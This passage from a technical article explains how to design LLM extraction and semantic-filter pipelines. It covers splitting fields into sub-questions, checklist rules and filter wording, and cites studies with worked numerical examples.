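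| Technique | How it works | Does it remove readings? |
|---|---|---|
| One call per field | The model reads the report once for sample_size, again for country, and so on | No, it only gives the model less to do at once |
| Passage before value | The model quotes the relevant sentences, then turns them into a value in the right format | No, though the quotes may reveal several candidates |
| Rows before cells | The model lists the treatment groups, then fills in the results for each | Partly, because someone has to define a row |
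| Sub-questions and a rule | The model answers several narrow questions, and a rule combines the answers | Yes, if the rule chooses a reading |

### Someone still has to choose

For the trial that randomised 120 patients, a developer could replace sample_size with three questions: how many patients did the researchers randomise, how many did they analyse, and how many completed the trial? The correct answers are 120, 112 and 104, and a reviewer can check each number against the report. But the review team still has to decide which of the three to use as the sample size in its calculations.

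The table shows what happens to three invented trials under two possible rules.

| Randomised | Analysed | Completed | Use analysed | Use analysed, or randomised if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112 | 104 | 112 | 112 |
| 80 | 70 | 68 | 70 | 70 |
| 50 | Not stated | Not stated | Null | 50 |

A third rule could always return the number randomised. The model's answers are the same under every rule, so the rule alone determines which reading is used. If the developer instead asks the model to pick the best of the three numbers, the model will use its default reading, as it would if given only the field name.

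A team that already knows it wants the number of participants analysed can get it with one well-described field. Splitting is more useful when the team hasn't decided which number it wants, or hasn't noticed that it needs to. A developer who has never thought about dropouts will probably notice three columns with different numbers. If the team changes its mind after 1,000 reports, it can change the rule and recompute the column without running the model again.

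Splitting an instruction works only if the smaller questions include the reading the team eventually wants. The questions can also be unclear, because the number analysed may differ between outcomes.

### One call per field

The usual argument for a separate call is that a model does better when it has less to keep track of. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, using 3,962 tweets about content moderation. They had eight models label features such as each tweet's topic, and compared the answers with human labels. Some prompts asked for one feature, and others asked for 4, 10 or 25 at once.

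For seven of the eight models, accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the one-feature prompts when the prompt asked for up to ten features, and fell by 1.6 to 6.1 points when it asked for 25. The eighth model, GPT-5-nano, lost 15.5 points. Prompt length didn't cause the drop, because a four-feature prompt padded to the same length with background text did as well as the ordinary four-feature prompt.

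So a team with 25 fields might gain a few points by dividing them into groups, but giving every field its own call seems hard to justify. With 40 fields and 10,000 documents, that would take 400,000 calls. Tweets are short, however, and the tradeoff could be different for trial reports.

Circi, Lionti and colleagues (2026), in *RegExtract*, tried a separate call for each field on longer documents. They used 20 documents from US states about PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals found in products such as non-stick pans. GPT-4o extracted six fields from each document, including its date, reference number and status (for example, whether it was a bill or a law). Separate calls gave better results on status but no clear advantage overall. The researchers concluded that most fields needed more context.

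They also tried two other ways of dividing the work. The table gives the results for the individual regulations inside the documents.

| Prompting | Regulations found (F1) | Average score for their values | Documents with valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 0.88 | 0.71 | 19 of 20 |
| Regulations separate from facts about the document | 0.93 | 0.71 | 16 of 20 |
| Values first, then the supporting passages | 0.94 | 0.67 | 18 of 20 |

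Splitting may have helped the model find more of the regulations, but it didn't improve the values. The scores exclude documents with invalid output, so each row covers a slightly different set of documents, which could easily explain gaps of a few hundredths.

A separate call can't fix an ambiguous instruction, such as the one for the reference number. One document may carry both "Substitute Senate Bill No. 292" and "Public Act No. 24-59". The annotators recorded whichever came first, but the prompt didn't tell the model to do so. When Circi and colleagues gave six models a combined prompt with examples, the models matched the annotators' reference number on only 40% to 60% of documents. GPT-4o got 53% on this field and 94% on the definition of PFAS. A model asked only for the reference number will still find two good answers. Telling it to use the first one would resolve the ambiguity,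 although the researchers say that either would serve the people who use the data.

### Finding the passage first

Extraction often involves finding a fact and then converting it, for example from "a hundred and twelve patients" to 112. Splitting these steps lets a reviewer see where a mistake happened. It can also show that the model found two suitable sentences, though it must still choose between them.

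Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, compared this approach with a single prompt. They tried to extract 42 fields for each comparison in 90 papers reporting experiments on intercropping, which means growing two crops together. In the two-step version, one call tagged the relevant values and passages, and a second call built the records from the tagged text. A third version used several AI agents that planned the work, labelled evidence and refined the records.

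The single prompt had the highest average score with all six open-weight models. Part of its lead came from producing output for more papers, since a missing output counted as an empty one. On papers where all three versions produced records, the single prompt still came first for four of the six models. Its best score was 0.577 on a measure similar to F1, so none of the methods was close to replacing a human.

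Lu and colleagues read the outputs for eight papers to find out why the longer pipelines did worse. The two-step version sometimes lost context when it reduced a paper to tagged passages. This matters for intercropping because a crop's yield is useful only when compared with its yield when grown alone under similar conditions, which may appear in another table. Giving the second step the full paper as well as the tagged passages could prevent some of this loss. The agents could carry early mistakes into later steps, and they produced 15 records for a paper that should have had two.

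Asking a model for evidence or narrower questions can also change how it interprets a field. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) wrote three prompts for the same 17 facts about hospital patients. One was ordinary prose, one asked the model to quote evidence first, and one asked a separate question about each fact. The model could answer "yes", "no" or "not documented" for each fact, and "no" was only for facts the doctor's note explicitly ruled out.

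The three prompts often led to different answers. Of the disagreements, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The prompt with separate questions at first differed systematically from the other two. For example, Murin reports that it led to "no" for cognitive impairment where they led to "not documented". An automatic rewrite of that prompt cut the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt was most accurate. But it suggests that a direct question can make a model more likely to answer "no" when a document doesn't mention the subject, even if the schema has a separate "not documented" option.

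### Naming the rows before filling the cells

Tables in trial reports can have a row for every treatment group, or for every combination of group, outcome and follow-up date. According to Kosuri and colleagues, a model that extracts such a table in one go often cuts it short or adds unrequested columns. EviStreams therefore first extracts the few columns that identify each row, such as the drug and dose, then makes a separate call to fill in the rest of each row.

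Whoever sets up the extraction has to decide what each row represents. If each row is a treatment group, sample_size should be the number of patients in that group, not the total for the trial. But the instruction still doesn't specify whether the model should return the number randomised to the group (60) or the number analysed (57).

Kosuri and colleagues compared the whole pipeline, with its separate groups of fields and row-by-row tables, against a single hand-tuned prompt that used the same field specifications. The table shows the pipeline's F1 minus the prompt's on their four collections, averaged over three models.

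| Collection | Tables | Single-value fields |
|---|---|---|
| Oral cancer | +0.027 | +0.003 |
| Antibiotics | −0.036 | −0.012 |
| Gum disease | −0.002 | −0.012 |
| Ibuprofen | 0.000 | +0.003 |

The largest average difference was 0.036, in favour of the single prompt. Most of it came from GPT-5.5, which scored 0.096 lower with the pipeline on the antibiotic tables, while Claude and Gemini each scored 0.005 lower. That collection has only ten trials, so a few badly handled tables could account for the loss.

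One would expect these small effects if splitting the work gives a model no new information about what a field means. However, the test switched several kinds of splitting on and off together, so a benefit from one could have cancelled out a loss from another. Kosuri and colleagues recommend the pipeline because people can inspect and approve its plan, and they don't claim it is consistently more accurate.

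### Replacing a judgment with a checklist

Some fields require a judgment, such as whether a trial had a high risk of bias. A developer can replace the judgment with yes-or-no questions and a rule for combining the answers. Most recent experiments on this use models as judges, grading a text against a list of criteria. Such grading is similar to filling in a field that requires judgment, but less similar to finding a sample size.

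The most encouraging result comes from *RubricsTree* (2026), which replaced general principles for grading AI health advice with a tree of yes-or-no criteria. Agreement with a panel of six experts rose from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787. But the new criteria may have contained guidance that the old principles lacked, so splitting may account for only part of the improvement.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested splitting separately from clarifying. They had a model break existing grading criteria into lists of smaller criteria without trying to clarify them. Five models then graded news summaries and chatbot conversations with the original criteria and with the lists. On the summaries, the correlation with expert ratings was 0.501 with the original criteria and 0.480 with the lists, a difference that could be due to chance. On the conversations, it was 0.730 with both.

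They then had a model rewrite the smaller criteria that the judges disagreed about most. On the summaries, this raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 with the original criteria to 0.646 (Krippendorff's alpha), but it didn't detectably change their agreement with the experts. Han and Kim's explanation, which also fits the tutoring study, is that the rewriting model didn't know which interpretation the experts held.

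Results that compare models only with each other call for caution. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a fixed checklist for grading answers to biomedical research questions raised the correlation between model judges from 0.35 to 0.82. The judges may have become more accurate, but the study didn't compare them with human experts.

Checklists may help more when people already agree on the answer. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) had eight models judge each case ten times and used a checklist only if the judgments varied. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 comparisons when the models picked the better of two responses, but in none when they rated a response from 1 to 5. Human annotators had agreed on over 90% of the pairs in one part of the data, while their ratings correlated at only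 0.353 to 0.519. However, the models were older, and the two tasks also differ in other ways.

### How the rule changes the answer

Even good sub-questions can give a poor result if the rule for combining their answers is too strict. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a model check whether 160 AI-written answers and summaries were faithful to their sources. Human annotators had found half of them faithful. The model either gave one overall verdict or went through a checklist in which a text had to pass every check.

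| Method | Faithful texts passed | Unfaithful texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Three checks did about as well as the overall verdict, but with ten checks the model rejected most of the faithful texts. When it read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful texts.

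One check, which forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supported, caused many of the errors. It failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run. The checklist was meant to reproduce the judgment of the annotators, but they had accepted light inference of this kind, so it settled an open choice differently from them.

The rest is arithmetic. Suppose each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good texts, and the mistakes are independent. The share of good texts that pass all ten is

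0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the rule allows one failure, the share rises to

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.91

In another test by Asgari and colleagues, on security reports, allowing a report to fail one check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. Having a model reword the checks over three rounds left the share at 5.6%. A looser rule can also let more bad reports through, so a team has to measure both kinds of error. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) also found that strict ways of combining criteria tended to lower agreement with people in tests on essay scoring and instruction following. The same problem can arise when a team screens documents against several criteria.

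Negative criteria also cause mistakes. In Han and Kim's trial, a response was supposed to pass only if it didn't ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had asked such questions and should fail, then marked the criterion as met. It is probably safer to ask "Does the response ask follow-up questions?" and let ordinary software turn a yes into a fail.

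### Errors along a chain

When each step depends on the one before, errors multiply. Suppose a pipeline finds the right passage 97% of the time, picks the right number from it 95% of the time and converts the number correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and no later step corrects an earlier one, the final value is right in

0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

of cases. A single prompt with 92% accuracy would do better, even though every step in the chain is more accurate than that.

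Separate calls for separate fields don't have this problem, because a mistake about the country doesn't affect the sample size. The three questions about sample size don't form a chain either if the rule uses only the number analysed. But if the rule falls back on the number randomised, and the model overlooks the 112 and returns null, the software will fill in 120. That value looks like any other in the column, so the pipeline should record which question it came from.

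If the model lists the rows first and misses a treatment group, no later call will fill in that group's results. Missing rows made up 75 of the 1,003 discrepancies that Kosuri and colleagues examined.

### Questions spread over a conversation

A developer might also ask the sub-questions one after another in the same conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) divided complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or database queries into short facts, and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Across 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the whole instruction at once, and it fell even in conversations with only two turns.

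The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then rely on their first answer. In extraction, a model that has already answered 120 for sample_size might keep that number even after the developer explains that the field means the number of patients analysed.

These models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and training seems to fix the weakness at least partly. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for missing information, which raised the accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B on divided instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. This result doesn't show how well today's leading models handle divided instructions without such training.

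An extraction pipeline can usually avoid the problem because the developer has all the instructions before the first call. It can send the sub-questions together in one message, or start a new conversation for each and include the full field specification every time.

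## Narrower filters

A pipeline often has to choose its documents before it extracts anything from them. A team reviewing diabetes trials may start with thousands of search results and want sample_size from only a few hundred. It can make the choice with a semantic filter, a yes-or-no condition in ordinary language that a model applies to each document. If D is the collection and p is the condition, the filter keeps

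kept(p) = { d in D : the model answers yes to p for d }

A filter is in effect a field with two permitted values, so it can be underspecified like any other field. Its mistakes are harder to notice than, say, a wrong sample size, because a document that the filter wrongly rejects has no row in the table for a reviewer to check.

### One condition, several sets of documents

Suppose a team filters 1,000 abstracts with the condition "is about diabetes treatment". The team wants every study that tests a way of lowering blood sugar, including diet and exercise. The table compares the broadest defensible reading of that condition with a narrower condition, "tests a drug that lowers blood sugar". The example uses invented numbers and assumes that the model makes no mistakes.

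| Subject of the abstract | Abstracts | Team wants it | Broad condition | Narrow condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a drug that lowers blood sugar | 60 | Yes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Test of diet or exercise to lower blood sugar | 30 | Yes | Keeps | Rejects |
| Treatment of a complication, such as eye disease | 25 | No | Keeps | Rejects |
| Treatment of gum disease in people with diabetes | 15 | No | Keeps | Rejects |
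| Cost of diabetes drugs | 20 | No | Keeps | Rejects |
| Anything else | 850 | No | Rejects | Rejects |

The broad condition keeps 150 abstracts, including all 90 that the team wants. The narrow one keeps 60, all of them wanted, but loses the 30 studies of diet and exercise. Screening studies often score filters with F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

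| Condition | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Narrow | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

F1 is higher for the narrow condition and F2 is higher for the broad one. If people will read everything the filter keeps, the broad condition gives them 60 unnecessary abstracts to read, which is usually better than losing a third of the evidence.

The narrow condition would also produce more agreement. Two careful readers would rarely disagree about it, but they could disagree about 90 of the 150 abstracts that the broad condition keeps, because only the drug tests count as diabetes treatment under every reading. The narrow condition is still wrong for this team, so high agreement on a strict filter is weak evidence that the filter does what its author wanted.

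### Narrowing and clarifying

Narrowing a condition reduces the number of documents it keeps, but not necessarily the number of ways to read it. For example, "Is about the treatment of type 2 diabetes" is narrower than the original condition but leaves unclear whether diet counts as treatment. A team can also clarify a condition without narrowing it.

A clearer condition for this team would be "tests any treatment meant to lower blood sugar in people with diabetes, including diet and exercise". It keeps the 90 abstracts the team wants, which is 60 fewer than the broadest reading of the original condition but 30 more than a drugs-only reading. If the model had been using the drugs-only reading, the clearer condition would make the filter broader.

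Some stricter wordings are also vaguer. "Is mainly about diabetes treatment" keeps fewer abstracts than "mentions diabetes treatment", but readers have to decide how much of an abstract "mainly" requires. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results that suggest how much this can matter. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged 50,000 film reviews. Its F1 was 0.95 against the dataset's labels for whether a review is positive, but 0.09 against GPT-4o's labels for whether a review "focuses on factual descriptions like technical details".

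The two models still gave the same answer for 91% of the reviews on the second condition, because both answered no to most of them. But the published scores imply that Llama kept about 9% and GPT-4o only about 0.5%, so Llama applied a much looser standard. Some of this difference is probably error by the smaller model, but "focuses on" has no obvious cut-off, and two good readers could also disagree about which reviews qualify.

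### When one condition implies another

If one condition is narrower than another, the broader one should keep every document the narrower one keeps. Every article about baseball is also about sports, so a team that has already filtered for sports should be able to search only those results for baseball. In symbols, p implies q on a collection if kept(p) is a subset of kept(q).

Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers follow this rule in *SemReuse*. They built a system that saves money by reusing the results of earlier filters, which works only if the rule holds. They wrote 47 filters in the order an analyst might use them, and listed 24 implications between them before running any model. The table shows the results for three open-weight models that applied the filters to 2,000 documents. The last column is the median share of the narrower filter's documents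 that the broader filter failed to keep.

| Model | Implications that held exactly, of 24 | Median share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 4 | 5.5% |

Llama succeeded only on a condition repeated word for word. One of the worst failures was on the implication from medicine to science. When filtering for science, Qwen and Mistral left out 62% to 66% of the documents they kept for medicine, and Llama left out 34%.

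This probably happened because the models interpreted "science" as research. An online post asking about a pill's side effects is about medicine, but many people wouldn't call it scientific. Each answer is defensible on its own, but together they violate the implication. Each model gave identical answers when the researchers repeated 200 of its judgments, so randomness doesn't explain the failures, and checking repeated runs would not have exposed them.

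A small test can also miss the inconsistency. For Mistral, 12 of the 24 implications held exactly on 500 documents, but only 4 did on 2,000. The models tested are fairly small, and stronger ones may be more consistent. The larger models tested had lower median losses than Llama but did no better on the worst cases.

Narrowing a search in stages can lose many of the documents that the last filter would have kept. If Llama would keep 100 documents for medicine from the whole collection, only about 66 of them remain after a first filter for science. When Tran-Truong and colleagues trusted the implications without checking them, they roughly halved the number of model calls but lost about a third of the documents that a full run would have kept. Checking samples and repairing the mistakes raised recall to 0.994 for Llama, but cut the savings to about 6% of the calls.

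Tran-Truong and colleagues also had a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, classify the relation between two conditions from their wording alone. It was right 84% of the time when it classified the first condition as narrower than the second, but only 46% of the time when it classified the two as conditions that no document could satisfy together.

One reason is that the correct relation depends on the collection. If every document in a collection has exactly one topic, "about hockey" and "about medicine" never overlap. A model given only the two phrases may answer that they can overlap, since an article on hockey injuries could fit both. Asking several yes-or-no questions instead of offering five possible relations raised the score from 2 to 6 on a set of eight test cases. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

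### Screening papers for a review

Literature screening gives more direct evidence on filter wording, because people have labelled which papers belong in the review. *SciLitBench* used a review of methods for automating literature reviews. Its simplest prompt asked whether a paper uses AI to automate any part of a scientific review. A second also listed steps to include, such as searching, removing duplicates and screening. A third added what to exclude, such as ordinary reviews of how a field like medicine uses AI.

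Across 22 open-weight models, the inclusion criteria raised average F2 by 17.0%, and adding the exclusions brought the total gain to 28.8%. The models differed widely, as their scores without example papers show.

| Prompt | Average of 22 models | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss 120B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.372 | 0.251 | 0.686 | 0.706 |
| With inclusions | 0.435 | 0.497 | 0.681 | 0.567 |
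| With inclusions and exclusions | 0.479 | 0.786 | 0.697 | 0.565 |

Only 52 of the 2,000 hand-labelled records were relevant, so a filter that kept everything would score about 0.12. Llama 3.3 scored not far above that with the bare question, and it gained the most from the full criteria. Of the seven models that scored above 0.6 with the bare question, three gained about 0.01 with the full criteria and four lost between 0.001 and 0.141. Even with the bare question, these models may have applied roughly the same criteria as the researchers. With so few relevant papers, differences of a few hundredths could also be due to chance.

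The added exclusions narrow the filter by removing papers that a quick reader might keep, because an ordinary review of AI in medicine mentions both AI and reviews. The added list of steps clarifies what counts as part of a review. It could also broaden the filter, since a reader might not otherwise count removing duplicates. The F2 scores don't show which change had the larger effect.

The researchers also adjusted the filter's strictness without changing its wording. They had several models vote on each paper and varied the number of votes it needed to pass. On the test records, the best precision at perfect recall was 0.275. Precision rose to 0.411 at a recall of 0.98 and to 0.450 at a recall of 0.95. The researchers chose the threshold with perfect recall and applied it to 40,981 more records. It kept 4,165, of which people confirmed 1,767.

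They then read 500 of the 36,816 rejected records and found two relevant papers, or 0.4%. At that rate, the filter would have missed about 147 relevant papers in total, putting recall near 92%. Because this estimate is based on only two papers, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 20 to 530. A filter that finds every relevant paper in a test with a few dozen of them can still miss many in a large collection.

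Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, looked for precision-oncology trials, which match cancer treatment to a patient's genes or other molecular features. They split this condition into four criteria. An article had to be a randomised controlled trial, study cancer patients, evaluate a treatment and involve genetic or molecular biomarkers. The last criterion doesn't specify whether a trial must use a biomarker to select patients or can simply measure one during treatment.

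The team revised its prompt for GPT-3.5, now an old model, on 100 articles until the model found all six relevant ones. On another 100 articles, it found six of seven. In a final check of 300 articles, it found 23 of the 25 relevant ones and also kept 28 irrelevant ones. The team intended the filter to be broad because reviewers would read everything it kept, which in one batch was 274 of 1,800 articles. Reviewers could remove the 28 irrelevant articles but could not recover the two missed trials.

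While revising the prompt, Chen and colleagues tried different wordings for each criterion, tested the criteria one at a time and together, and changed the prompt's layout. In their experience, clear wording mattered most, then whether they tested the criteria one at a time or together, then layout. They didn't measure these effects separately, so the ranking is only a reasonable hint.

Testing criteria one at a time has the same weakness as a strict checklist, because a mistake on any one criterion excludes the article. But separate answers show which criterion caused each rejection. If most of the disputed articles fail on biomarkers, the team knows to rewrite the biomarker definition.

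### Accuracy measured against a model

Running a large model on every document is expensive, so much of the research on semantic filters is about getting the same result with fewer calls. In a common design, a cheaper model scores every document and settles the clear cases, and the large model judges only the uncertain ones. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group behind the film-review test, compared four such systems (LOTUS, BARGAIN, ScaleDoc and Task Cascade). It defined accuracy as agreement with the large model.

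That is a sensible way to test a shortcut, but it can't detect when the large model misinterprets a term. If the large model takes "diabetes treatment" to mean drugs only, a system that copies all its answers scores 100% and misses every study of diet and exercise.

For some conditions, the share of documents kept depends heavily on the choice of large model. The same comparison used two large models in turn as the standard. The table shows the share each model kept for four of the ten conditions, with the wording of the conditions shortened.

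| Condition | Documents | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract has a promise not to sue over or challenge intellectual property | 489 | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| Medical text aims to evaluate a therapy | 10,000 | 34.7% | 19.2% |
| Film's protagonist makes a critical decision based on false information | 1,000 | 17.5% | 31.6% |
| Game review is positive overall | 90,000 | 42.7% | 43.5% |

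Gemma kept 231 of the 489 contracts and Qwen kept 92, so they disagreed on at least 139, or 28%. A system that copied Gemma perfectly would therefore match Qwen on at most 72% of contracts, while the target in the comparison was 95%. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether one model misread the contracts or one applied the filter more strictly.

Overall agreement can also make two models look more alike than they are. In the SemReuse tests, any two models agreed on 92% to 97% of documents but shared only 49% to 70% of the ones they kept. For example, suppose two models each keep 100 of 1,000 documents, with 70 in common. They agree on 940 documents, or 94%, but share only 54% of the 130 that at least one of them kept.

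Other research on filters varies in what it treats as the correct answer. In *Towards Online Adaptive LLM-based Semantic Filtering*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also define their accuracy target by a large model's judgment. In *PROBE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tries to reproduce the model's labels cheaply, but they score the final results against labels from existing benchmarks and state that they don't assume the model's labels are true.

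| Study | Standard for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, comparison of four systems | A large model's answers |
| Zou and colleagues | A large model's answers, for the accuracy target |
| Tran-Truong and colleagues | The model's own answers in tests with real models, dataset labels in larger simulations |
| Hou and colleagues, film reviews and other data | Dataset labels for seven conditions, GPT-4o's answers for five |
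| Zhao and colleagues | Benchmark labels |

In the PROBE results, running the large model on every candidate gave an average F1 of 0.797 against the benchmark labels, and the cheaper system reached 0.762. The first kind of score, which compares against the large model's own answers, would have given the large model a perfect 1 and missed any errors it made. Benchmark labels can also be wrong, but where they differ from the model's answers, they can expose its errors.

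### Revising a filter after seeing the results

People often work out what they want from a filter by looking at what it returns. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) reports a study of ten people using a tool for building document pipelines. All ten wrote an instruction without first reading through the documents, then looked at the output and revised.

One participant wanted to know whether patients trusted their doctors and added a yes-or-no field for trust. The model answered yes for every transcript. The participant then asked for a score from 1 to 5, which could be converted back to yes or no by counting only scores above 4 as yes. A score is useful for narrowing a vague condition because the person can read a few cases on either side of the cut-off and then move it without running the model again.

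The researchers also analysed more than 1,500 runs of a public version of the tool. When users changed their instructions, 47% of the prompts became more specific, 16% became simpler and 37% kept about the same level of detail. A more specific prompt could be narrower, clearer or both. Most of these pipelines extracted or classified information, so the study gives only indirect evidence about filters.

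It also separates the problem of finding out what users want from the problem of expressing it clearly. A filter makes it harder for users to find out what they want. A team that sees a few studies of diet may realise it wants them and add "including diet and exercise" to the condition. But if the filter has already rejected all 30, nothing in the output will prompt the team to ask for them.

Reading some of the rejected documents is a cheap remedy. In the diabetes example, the narrow condition rejects 940 abstracts, 30 of which the team wants. If someone reads a random 100 of the 940, the chance of seeing at least one of the 30 is about

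1 − (1 − 100/940)³⁰ ≈ 0.97

The reader still has to recognise that a study of diet belongs in the review, so it helps to ask whether the team could use each abstract rather than whether the filter applied its condition correctly.
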